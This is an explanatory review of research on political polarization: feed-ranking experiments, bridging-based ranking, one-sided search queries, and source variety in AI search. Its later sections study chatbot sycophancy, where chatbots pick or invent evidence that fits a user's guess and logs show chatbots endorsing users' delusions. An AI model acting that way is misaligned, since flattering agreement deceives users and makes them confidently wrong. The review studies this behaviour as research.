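In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. Their feeds stayed as they were for the first three days, and the changes ran for the remaining seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the treatment group's own politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

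People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) likens the warming to about three years of change in the general US population. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be close to zero. The two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which adds some weight to the results. The researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

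The two effects came from very different changes in exposure. Before the changes, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile by the researchers' definition. Pushing hostile posts down the feed reduced exposure to them by 91%, or roughly 15 posts a day, while inserting them raised it by 23%, or about 4 posts a day. The effects may have been similar in size because the added posts all came from the participant's own side, or the similarity may be a coincidence, given the wide intervals.

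In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, again out of 100, when the extension pushed hostile posts down, and similar increases when it added them. In a survey after the experiment, people reported how often they had felt these emotions while reading social media that week, and there was no significant difference. The change in warmth did appear in that later survey, so it was probably more than a passing mood.

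Two differences may explain why this experiment reduced hostility when much larger ones on Facebook did not. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Quattrociocchi suggests that changing the political leaning of posts often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. The experiments also differed in how much hostile material they could remove. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and about a tenth of everything these people saw was hostile. Nyhan and colleagues had far less uncivil content to remove and barely reduced it. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the intervention on X was clearly much more direct.

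The result may not hold for most users or for long. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo pointed out that participants had to use X in a web browser and agree to install software that altered it. He also said it is unclear how long the effect lasts or whether it influences voting. The experiment took place during a presidential campaign, when feeds contained a lot of hostility to remove.

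Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X or in the rates at which people liked and reposted what they saw. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore be able to demote hostile political posts without losing much activity, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest loss.

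### Ranking posts by approval from both sides

One proposal is to replace demoted hostile posts with posts that people on both sides like. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes as a family of methods for increasing understanding and trust across divides. The most common version ranks each item by how well it does among groups that usually disagree.

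*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) sets out the difference from ordinary popularity. A popularity ranking counts all approvals:

score = number of people who approve

The bridging version works out the approval rate in each political group and uses only the lowest:

score = the lower of (approval rate among Democrats, approval rate among Republicans)

Suppose that 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans see three invented posts:

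| Post | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Total approvals | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks Republican senators | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Mocks Democratic senators | 15 | 75 | 90 | 15% |
| Explains a plan to cut hospital bills | 40 | 45 | 85 | 40% |

Ranking by popularity puts the attack on Republicans first and the hospital plan last. The bridging score reverses this order, because the attack's extra approvals come from one side and don't raise its score.

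The rule can also produce odd results. A post that 39 Democrats and 95 Republicans like ranks below the hospital plan, even though the post has 134 approvals and the plan has 85. A photograph of a puppy might rank above them all without helping anyone settle a disagreement.

X already uses a form of cross-side approval in Community Notes, a feature in which volunteers write notes that add context to posts. A note appears publicly only if people on both sides of politics rate it as helpful. The software infers differences in viewpoint from the pattern of people's ratings, without asking for their party, and places them along a continuous range rather than in two camps. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the feature, reports survey evidence that this method chose notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful, and did so better than a method without bridging.

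That test showed the software could find notes with broad appeal, but it did not measure whether reading them makes people less hostile or more willing to compromise. *Bridging Systems* (2023) reported limited evidence for using diverse approval as a signal, and the first field test on people's own feeds came in 2024.

### Six months of alternative rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' usual ones on X, Facebook and Reddit. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week. The extension worked only on computers, so it did not change participants' feeds on their phones.

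One ranking, called Diverse Approval, used the cross-side rule. It replaced posts about political and social issues with other posts on such issues. A language model had rated each replacement from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat would find it, and again for the average Republican. A post needed at least 3 on both ratings, and the higher its lower rating, the more likely it was to be selected. The restriction to political and social issues excluded posts that appeal to both sides but have no political or social content, such as pictures of puppies.

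The table shows the effect of each ranking on an index of affective polarization, which combined warmth ratings with questions about having friends in each party. A negative number means less polarization. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization, in standard deviations | Time on X, in minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | +0.15 (not significant) |
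| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a liberal sceptical of immigration | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.51 |
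| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied leanings | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| All five together | | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | +0.32 |

The cross-side ranking had the smallest estimated effect, which was not significant. It was also the only ranking that reduced time on X, by half a minute from an average of about three minutes a day. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking also replaced political posts, but its users spent more time on X, so replacing posts cannot fully explain the reduction.

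This is a weak test of the idea behind cross-side approval because the ranking used a language model's guesses about what the average member of each party would like, and the team did not systematically check those guesses against real people. Community Notes uses real ratings. The intervals for the five rankings also overlap too much to show which works best.

The overall reduction of 0.027 standard deviations is close to the 0.03 that Levy found after offering people opposing news on Facebook. It is statistically significant, but an ineffective treatment would produce a result this strong by chance about once in 40 tests, and the researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one fell by 1.5 degrees, with an interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 0.1. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and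 colleagues' experiment, but that figure measures only warmth towards opponents. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the point estimates suggest that about half of the narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own party.

Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, knowledge of the news or empathy with the other party, though trust in people in general rose slightly. The empathy questions, which were the study's closest measure of openness to compromise, asked whether people found it hard to see things from the other party's point of view and whether they thought it important to try.

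The new rankings also made participants' reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covered useful learning, meaningful contact with others, and upsetting or harmful content. The decline came mainly from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. Time on Facebook fell by about 0.4 minutes a day and time on Reddit by about 0.2, while time on X rose.

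About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. Dropout rates were similar with and without the new rankings, which makes serious bias less likely. But the people who remained were unusually patient, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could achieve more by changing the ranking for everyone. The change would reach phones, people would see less divisive material from their friends, and politicians and journalists might write differently if conciliatory posts reached more readers. Like the Facebook experiments, their experiment changed only individual participants' feeds, so it could not test these effects.

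## Searching with a search engine or a chatbot

Unlike a feed, a search starts with words the user types, and those words can make the results one-sided even if the software treats every user alike. Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined this effect in 21 studies with 9,906 participants, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?*, Urminsky contrasts the effect with a filter bubble, in which a platform learns about its users and selects material for them without being asked.

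### How a question shapes its own answer

Suppose a woman suspects that coffee is bad for her and searches for "caffeine health risks". The search engine is tuned to return the most relevant pages, which for that query are about risks. She reads about insomnia and a racing heart, and still suspects that coffee is bad for her. A man who expects coffee to be good for him types "caffeine health benefits", reads different pages and keeps his opinion too. Leung and Urminsky call this the narrow search effect.

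People's beliefs were weakly linked to the search terms they chose. Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people for their beliefs about caffeine and five other topics, and then for a search term on each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. A quarter of the caffeine terms leaned towards risks or benefits, and the share of leaning terms for the other topics ranged from 9% to 34%. The correlation between belief and search term was 0.13 for caffeine, so beliefs explained less than 2% of the variation in the terms. The correlation was 0.34 among 713 other people who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had picked their term to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

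The link from results to belief was much stronger. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, and then asked them to rate how healthy caffeine is on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.06 after searching for benefits, 4.43 for both and 3.51 for risks. The difference between the benefits and risks groups has a d of 1.08, so a random person from the first group would rate caffeine as healthier than a random person from the second about 78% of the time. On the other five topics, d ranged from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy.

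To check whether the query's wording alone swayed people, the researchers gave 251 people one of the three caffeine queries but showed everyone the same balanced results. The three groups' beliefs did not differ. The search results could also affect what people did. In a laboratory study of 346 students, 52% of those who had searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

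A chatbot's replies had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed two groups, 774 people in total, answers from ChatGPT's older GPT-3.5 model to opposite queries. The groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.5), even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view.

These experiments assigned people opposite queries, so they show how far one-sided results can move beliefs, but they are weaker evidence of how much people's own queries keep their beliefs in place. In another experiment, 751 people rated caffeine before and after a Google search. Half chose their own search term, and half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point in a person's first rating predicted 0.64 extra points in the second rating after their own search, and 0.55 after the balanced one. Two people who started two points apart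 would therefore end about 1.3 points apart after their own searches and 1.1 apart after balanced ones.

The balanced search produced modestly more convergence. Leung and Urminsky estimate that the slant of people's queries accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64 connection between earlier and later beliefs, or about 7%. Most of the connection had some other cause, and a single search may not change most people's minds much.

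### Broadening the results or urging people to search widely

When Leung and Urminsky had some participants run a second search about caffeine, these participants' final beliefs were no less tied to their original ones than after a single search. The study had only 130 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from searching more.

Another study asked 431 people to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. When the question came after people had given their opinions, and so could not affect them, those who had searched for benefits rated caffeine 1.67 points higher than those who had searched for risks. When it came before the search, the gap was 0.87 points, about half as large. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), a cue to broaden one's perspective served a similar purpose.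 One participant realized that they had been asking only about positive things because the AI search tool had presented only positive things.

Leung and Urminsky then changed the results without telling the participants. In one study, 193 people typed any caffeine query they liked into a search engine the researchers had built. For some, it alternated the results for that query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". These people rated caffeine at 4.72, compared with 4.22 for those who saw only the results for their own query. In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer covering several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer viewed ageing more favourably, by 0.58 points (d of about 0.4). People did not find the broader material less useful or less relevant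 in either study.

Broadening probably worked better because it supplied the missing information. A woman who reflects on her query still has ten pages about risks and has to imagine what other pages would have told her. The findings also show that people did not simply ignore evidence against their views.

No study compared the two remedies directly, and the outcomes differed. The broadened results raised average beliefs about caffeine and ageing, apparently because people's own queries had mostly brought up bad news. A higher average is not necessarily more accurate, and people who disagreed may not have moved closer together. Only the study of 751 people tested something close to whether they did, and it assigned a balanced query rather than changing the software.

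Broader results might also change opinions less in politics, where people are more attached to their views. Participants in Levy's Facebook study saw more news from the other side but barely changed their views on political issues. Leung and Urminsky expect weaker effects on polarized topics. They also warn that broadening a search could expose some users to more false claims on topics where such claims are common.

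### Web search and chat

People type keywords into a search engine but often write to a chatbot in full sentences, which leave more room for their opinions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran an early test of whether this makes searches more one-sided. They asked 115 people in the United States to research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt forgiveness, then write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a neutral chatbot based on a 2023 version of GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents for each topic.

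Everyone had to enter at least three queries. The researchers measured their slant like this:

query bias = % of queries favouring the user's existing view − % opposing it

A supporter of universal health care who asked twice about its benefits, once about its costs and once for a definition would score 50 − 25 = 25 points.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the chatbot an opinion that matched or opposed the user's. They recruited 148 new people and reused the 75 neutral-chatbot users from the first experiment as the comparison group. The table combines both experiments. Positive numbers mean the result favoured the person's original side.

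| System in Sharma and colleagues | Query bias, in points | Attitude shift (six-point scale) | Essay sentences for minus against own view, in points | Extra agreement with a new article on own side (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (40 people) | 1.5 | 0.03 | 35.4 | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot (75) | 15.6 | 0.00 | 34.8 | 1.84 |
| Agreeing chatbot (73) | 42.9 | 0.27 | 51.7 | 2.44 |
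| Opposing chatbot (75) | 12.3 | 0.08 | 15.6 | 1.51 |

Query bias measures how much people's queries favored their own side, which affected what they were likely to see. It was clearly higher with the neutral chatbot than with web search, and links to sources made no difference. Since people entered about three and a half queries each, a bias of 15.6 points means they entered roughly half a query more for their own side than against it.

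People who used web search and people who used the neutral chatbot did not differ in their attitudes or essays. But when everyone then read two new articles, one supporting each side, the chatbot users favoured the article on their own side more strongly than the web search users did.

The query measure also leaves out web searchers' choice of which results to open. On average, they clicked on 4.48 articles that supported their view and 3.28 that opposed it, a gap of about 15% of those clicks. This is close to the query bias of the chatbot users. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that web searchers may have been just as selective when choosing articles as chatbot users were when writing queries.

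An agreeing chatbot made queries far more one-sided. It may also have pushed attitudes further towards the user's side, but the shift of 0.27 points was not quite significant compared with the neutral chatbot (p = 0.053), and the neutral group came from the earlier experiment. Users noticed when a chatbot opposed them, but they did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. The opposing chatbot did not make queries detectably more balanced than the neutral one did. It led to more balanced essays, but that result was also borderline, and people can write down an argument without accepting it. Later experiments used chatbots instructed to validate people's political views in conversation rather than during a search.

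A newer comparison found no difference in beliefs between chatbot users and search users. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people research a familiar debate, such as whether schools should require uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Attitudes stayed the same for 66% of chatbot users and 68% of search users, and became stronger for 16% and 18%, respectively. Certainty was almost identical, at 4.37 and 4.36 out of 5. Chatbot users listed 2.8 new arguments afterwards and search users 2.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the chatbot users had spent longer on the task.

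The study was too small to exclude modest effects, and 70% of the participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, so it is not a repeat of the American experiment. Its result on attitudes agrees with that of Sharma and colleagues. Yu and colleagues did not report whether the queries leaned towards people's existing views, so the study does not show whether chat still makes queries more one-sided.

Other recent work suggests that chat still narrows what people ask for. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), ChatGPT users began with a narrow query in 33% of their recorded learning sessions, compared with 4% for Google users. Some asked about their own circumstances rather than for an overview, and others continued an old conversation.

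*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) found a similar problem in a task that did not involve opinions. People in New York and New Jersey chose an event from several thousand listed on Ticketmaster, with a chance of winning real tickets. Those who had both a chatbot and the usual menus valued their chosen event about 22% more than those who had only the chatbot. Without menus, people asked for the kinds of event they assumed were available, so they searched too narrowly or asked for things that were not listed. The problem mainly affected people who were browsing, rather than those looking for a particular artist or team. More advanced models did not help, presumably because people were still asking them narrow questions.

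### How varied the sources are in AI search

An AI search tool's answer depends on the user's query, but also on which sources the tool cites and what it takes from them. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real Google queries to several systems, including GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, with web search switched on; AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results; and the AI search service Perplexity, running a Grok model.

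| Sources in Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with at least one source | 97.0% | 57.8% | 74.5% | 99.8% |
| Average sources per query | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Different websites in total | 7,606 | 14,279 | 22,562 | 26,891 |
| Share from encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
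| Share from news media | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Share from social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

(Overviews averaged 7.0 sources when they appeared. The 4.0 seems to count the queries that produced none.)

All three AI systems cited fewer websites than ordinary Google results contained, partly because they cited fewer pages. GPT-4o mini made about 35,000 citations, with one different website for every 4.6 citations. Ordinary Google results had one for every 3.8, even though their list was longer and repeats become more likely as a list grows. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to have relied on a narrower set of websites. AI Overviews had one different website for every 3.1 citations, so this comparison does not show that their range was narrower beyond the effect of citing fewer pages.

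Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, did find less variety in AI Overviews. They ran more than 11,000 queries from 243 countries and converted each sentence of an overview, and each snippet of text in the ordinary results, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated:

variety = average of (1 − similarity) across all pairs of sentences or snippets

The overviews had less variety on every topic, even after the researchers paraphrased both kinds of text to remove differences in style. Some of this gap is expected because sentences in one answer build on each other, while snippets come from separate pages. Aral and colleagues also found that overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites. Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones, but only about a fifth of the websites had a political rating.

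Two studies found similarly low overlap between the sources in AI Overviews and those in ordinary search results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) puts it at 18%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that overviews on medical questions cited 44% of the top five ordinary results, but this figure leaves out the many sources that only the overviews cited. As a share of all the sources from either, the medical overlap is about 20%. Low overlap means that people see different sources, which may or may not express different opinions.

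Many people will read only the summary. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and 15% when none did, although the searches that produce summaries may differ in other ways. The wording of the summary may therefore matter more than its list of sources. Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews drew much less on the forum pages they cited than on their other sources. Tentative words such as "perhaps" made up 1.0% of AI Overviews, compared with 1.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers with web search and 2.5% without it. Less hedging might make readers more certain, but Huang and colleagues did not test readers or measure political slant. Their queries dated from around 2018 and were mostly requests for information rather than questions about contested issues.

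*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on opinions about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly varied whether AI search results favoured or opposed the system, and whether their tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant strongly affected people's opinions, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

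## A rule-guessing game and the theory of misplaced certainty

A one-sided query tends to return one-sided results, and a chatbot can add to the slant by agreeing with the guess behind the query. The more often it would agree with a wrong guess, the less confidence its agreement justifies.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that her guess is right. An honest adviser agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. If the adviser agrees on three separate occasions, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

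chance she is right = (0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 95%

A sycophantic adviser agrees with a user 95% of the time when she is right and 90% of the time when she is wrong. By the same formula, one agreement justifies only 54% confidence that she is right. If she mistakes the sycophant for an honest adviser, she will be about 41 points too confident. The sycophant's agreement is still evidence, but it is so weak that she would need 55 agreements to justify 95% confidence.

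The mistake matters most when her guess is wrong. An honest adviser would then agree three times in a row only about 3% of the time, while the sycophant would do so 73% of the time.

### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) looked for this kind of misplaced confidence with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In Wason's version, people learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule. They try to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each set fits. Many people guess something like "increasing even numbers" and test it with sets such as 8-10-12. These fit, but so would 1-2-3, because the rule is "increasing numbers".

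Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, and it is often sensible. If few things fit the true rule, checking examples that people expect to fit is close to the best way to learn. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, because every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, so the person never sees a result that shows the guess is wrong.

Batista and Griffiths had a chatbot running GPT-5.1 choose the examples instead. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants played three rounds, and in each one they saw a set of numbers, wrote down their guess and rated its chance of being correct from 0 to 100. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, so the final guess depended on just two sets that the chatbot supplied. Its instructions varied at random between participants:

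| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess (8-10-12 for "increases by 2") | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the participant's guess (2-8-14 for "increases by 2") | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

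Whether examples fitted or broke people's guesses had a large effect on their confidence (d = 1.04), and the effect was almost as large among people who never found the rule. In that group, confidence rose by 10.5 points with fitting examples and fell by 15.8 with conflicting ones, so agreement made people surer of wrong answers.

The evidence on discovery is more mixed. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with fitting examples than with conflicting ones, but the gap of 5.7 percentage points was not significant. Significantly fewer people found the rule with the default chatbot than with conflicting examples, though only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The clearest difference was between the default chatbot and random examples, which led to almost five times as many discoveries. That comparison was exploratory, and 16% of the random group left before giving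 a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw fitting examples. Even if everyone who left had failed to find the rule, the random group's rate would still have been about 25%.

Random examples probably worked better than deliberate counterexamples because they ruled out more guesses at once. The set 2-8-14 rules out "numbers that go up by two", but it still fits "increasing even numbers" and "equal steps". The set 18-4-10 rules out all three. A chatbot that always contradicts the user also chooses its evidence according to what the user thinks, and may leave out much of what the user needs to know.

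Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot was indistinguishable from one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Their test was lenient, since its margin allowed a gap in discovery rates of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's own rate. The default behaviour may also not have been flattery. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may have treated a guess as a request to verify it, and supplied a supporting example to be helpful. In another group, whose chatbot praised their thinking but had no instructions about examples, 11.8% found the rule. Choosing examples to fit the guess may therefore matter more than a flattering tone.

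The game took about five minutes and nobody had a personal stake in the answer, so the effect on confidence might be much smaller for political and moral beliefs.

### Why confidence can rise without progress

Batista and Griffiths explain the result with a model of a user who reasons perfectly but misunderstands where the examples come from. After some initial evidence d₀, the user gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, which she picks in proportion to those probabilities. The chatbot then supplies a new piece of evidence, d₁. The two kinds of chatbot differ only in how they draw it:

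honest chatbot: d₁ comes from p(d | the true process)

sycophantic chatbot: d₁ comes from p(d | h*)

The honest chatbot picks an example from the world as it is. The sycophantic one picks an example from the world as it would be if the user's guess were true. The user assumes that she is getting the first kind of evidence, and updates in the usual way:

p(h | d₀, d₁) is proportional to p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

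With an honest chatbot, the evidence accumulates in favour of whichever hypothesis best matches reality. With a sycophantic one, the average belief across many users stays where it started:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

In an invented example, 100 gardeners each think a plant has a 60% chance of preferring shade and a 40% chance of preferring sun. Reports from other gardens will favour shade 80% of the time if the plant prefers shade and 30% of the time if it prefers sun. Sixty gardeners tell the chatbot "shade" and forty tell it "sun".

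The sycophantic chatbot gives shade reports to 48 of the first 60 gardeners (80%) and 12 of the other 40 (30%), for a total of 60 shade reports and 40 sun reports. By Bayes' rule, a gardener who gets a shade report believes in shade at 80%, and one who gets a sun report believes in it at 30%. Every gardener's belief has changed, but the average is (60 × 80% + 40 × 30%) / 100 = 60%, the same as before, so the group as a whole has learned nothing.

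If the plant prefers sun, an honest chatbot would give 30 gardeners a shade report and 70 a sun report. Their average belief in shade would fall to 45%, closer to the truth.

If the sycophantic exchange went on long enough, about 60 gardeners would become nearly certain of shade and 40 nearly certain of sun, whichever was true. They all started with the same opinion, so in this model sycophancy creates disagreement as well as overconfidence. This can happen without any of them being biased or wanting a particular answer, but only if they never suspect the chatbot and hear from nobody else.

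### Spiralling belief in an ideal reasoner

Some users have come to believe outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases of what the press calls "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiraling". *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to test whether sycophancy could cause such spirals in someone who reasons perfectly.

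Their simulated user wants to know whether a statement is true, for example that vaccines are safe. It is true, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
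3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will best support the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that every reply is impartial.

The setting π (pi) is the share of replies that are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 100-round conversations at each of eleven values of π, and counted those in which the user at any point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

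Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), so she reaches 99% once she has heard twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth. With an impartial chatbot this happens in less than 1% of conversations. With a sycophantic one, the chance that the next report supports the falsehood depends on what she already believes:

chance = π × (her belief in the falsehood) + (1 − π) × 0.4

If π is 0.8 and she is undecided, the next report has a 48% chance of being misleading, so the evidence leans slightly towards the truth. A single misleading report raises her belief in the falsehood to 60%. This raises the chance that the next report is misleading to 56%, so the evidence now leans towards the falsehood.

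Chandra and colleagues found significantly more spirals at every value of π above zero, even 0.1, than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became convinced of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on which opinion they had happened to voice first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also caused spirals, but fewer, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinions.

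Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate the effect. As in the number game, true evidence can still mislead, because the chatbot can choose which of two pieces to report. When the user voices the falsehood, at least one of the two supports it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random.

The size of the problem depends heavily on π. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50 to 70% for real chatbots, based on an earlier study of medical and mathematical questions. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but the models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 15%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot invents evidence. If π is below about 17%, the formula above gives less than 50% even for a user who is certain of the falsehood, so a spiral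 requires a run of bad luck.

The user's starting belief also matters. Most people do not give an outlandish idea a 50% chance. If the user starts at 1%, she will hardly ever voice the idea, and even with π at 0.8 the next report will support it only about 9% of the time. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. Their simulation explains how an open question becomes a firm conviction better than it explains how someone comes to take a strange idea seriously.

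### Whether knowing about sycophancy protects the user

The simulated user above reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic reply works but not how often the chatbot gives one. She estimates this rate, π, during the conversation while also judging the statement. If the chatbot keeps supporting her opinions whichever way they lean, she infers that π is high and gives its replies less weight.

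When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, informed users still spiraled significantly more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. Above that, the flattery was so frequent that they noticed it. A chatbot that reported only true evidence could also mislead informed users, and it did so more often than one that invented evidence, perhaps because selective reporting is harder to detect.

But these increases are tiny. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the chart for informed users goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) re-ran the model with 50-round conversations, and 44.5% of naive users became deluded at a π of 0.8. The rate for informed users stayed below 0.2% at every value of π.

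A person who starts at 50% and understands how her evidence reaches her has, mathematically, at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small increase in risk could still affect many people when a billion use chatbots. But their model suggests that knowing about sycophancy prevents nearly all the harm if the user knows as much as the model's informed user and can do the same calculations.

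Real people get much vaguer warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot slightly less (d = −0.18 for moral trust) and see it as less objective (d = −0.11). It did not significantly change how sure they were that they were right (d = −0.08) or their repair intention (d = 0.06). The study could have missed small benefits, since the 95% intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 in feeling right and increases of 0.17 in repair intention.

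People warned that a chatbot "may" agree with them aren't told how much to discount its agreement. They may learn that from experience. The results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) are consistent with users allowing for the usual amount of sycophancy but not for any beyond that. The banner study also asked people to judge their own conduct, and they may find it harder to discount being told that they behaved well than to discount a claim about vaccines.

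### The chatbot's memory, friends and outside evidence

In the simulation, each sycophantic reply depends only on the user's latest statement. Real chatbots also respond to their own earlier messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of whom came from the Human Line Project or through contacts in the media. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

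A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users, which supports the idea of a feedback loop. But the strongest influence was that of chatbots' earlier messages on their own later ones. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot for only a turn or two, while the chatbot's effect on itself lasted several turns. Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't include this lasting effect, so it may underestimate how long a false belief can persist in a real conversation.

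Mehta and colleagues cannot prove from the logs that the chatbots caused the delusions. They could test only whether one party's messages helped predict the other's, and something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, might have affected both. They also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without becoming deluded.

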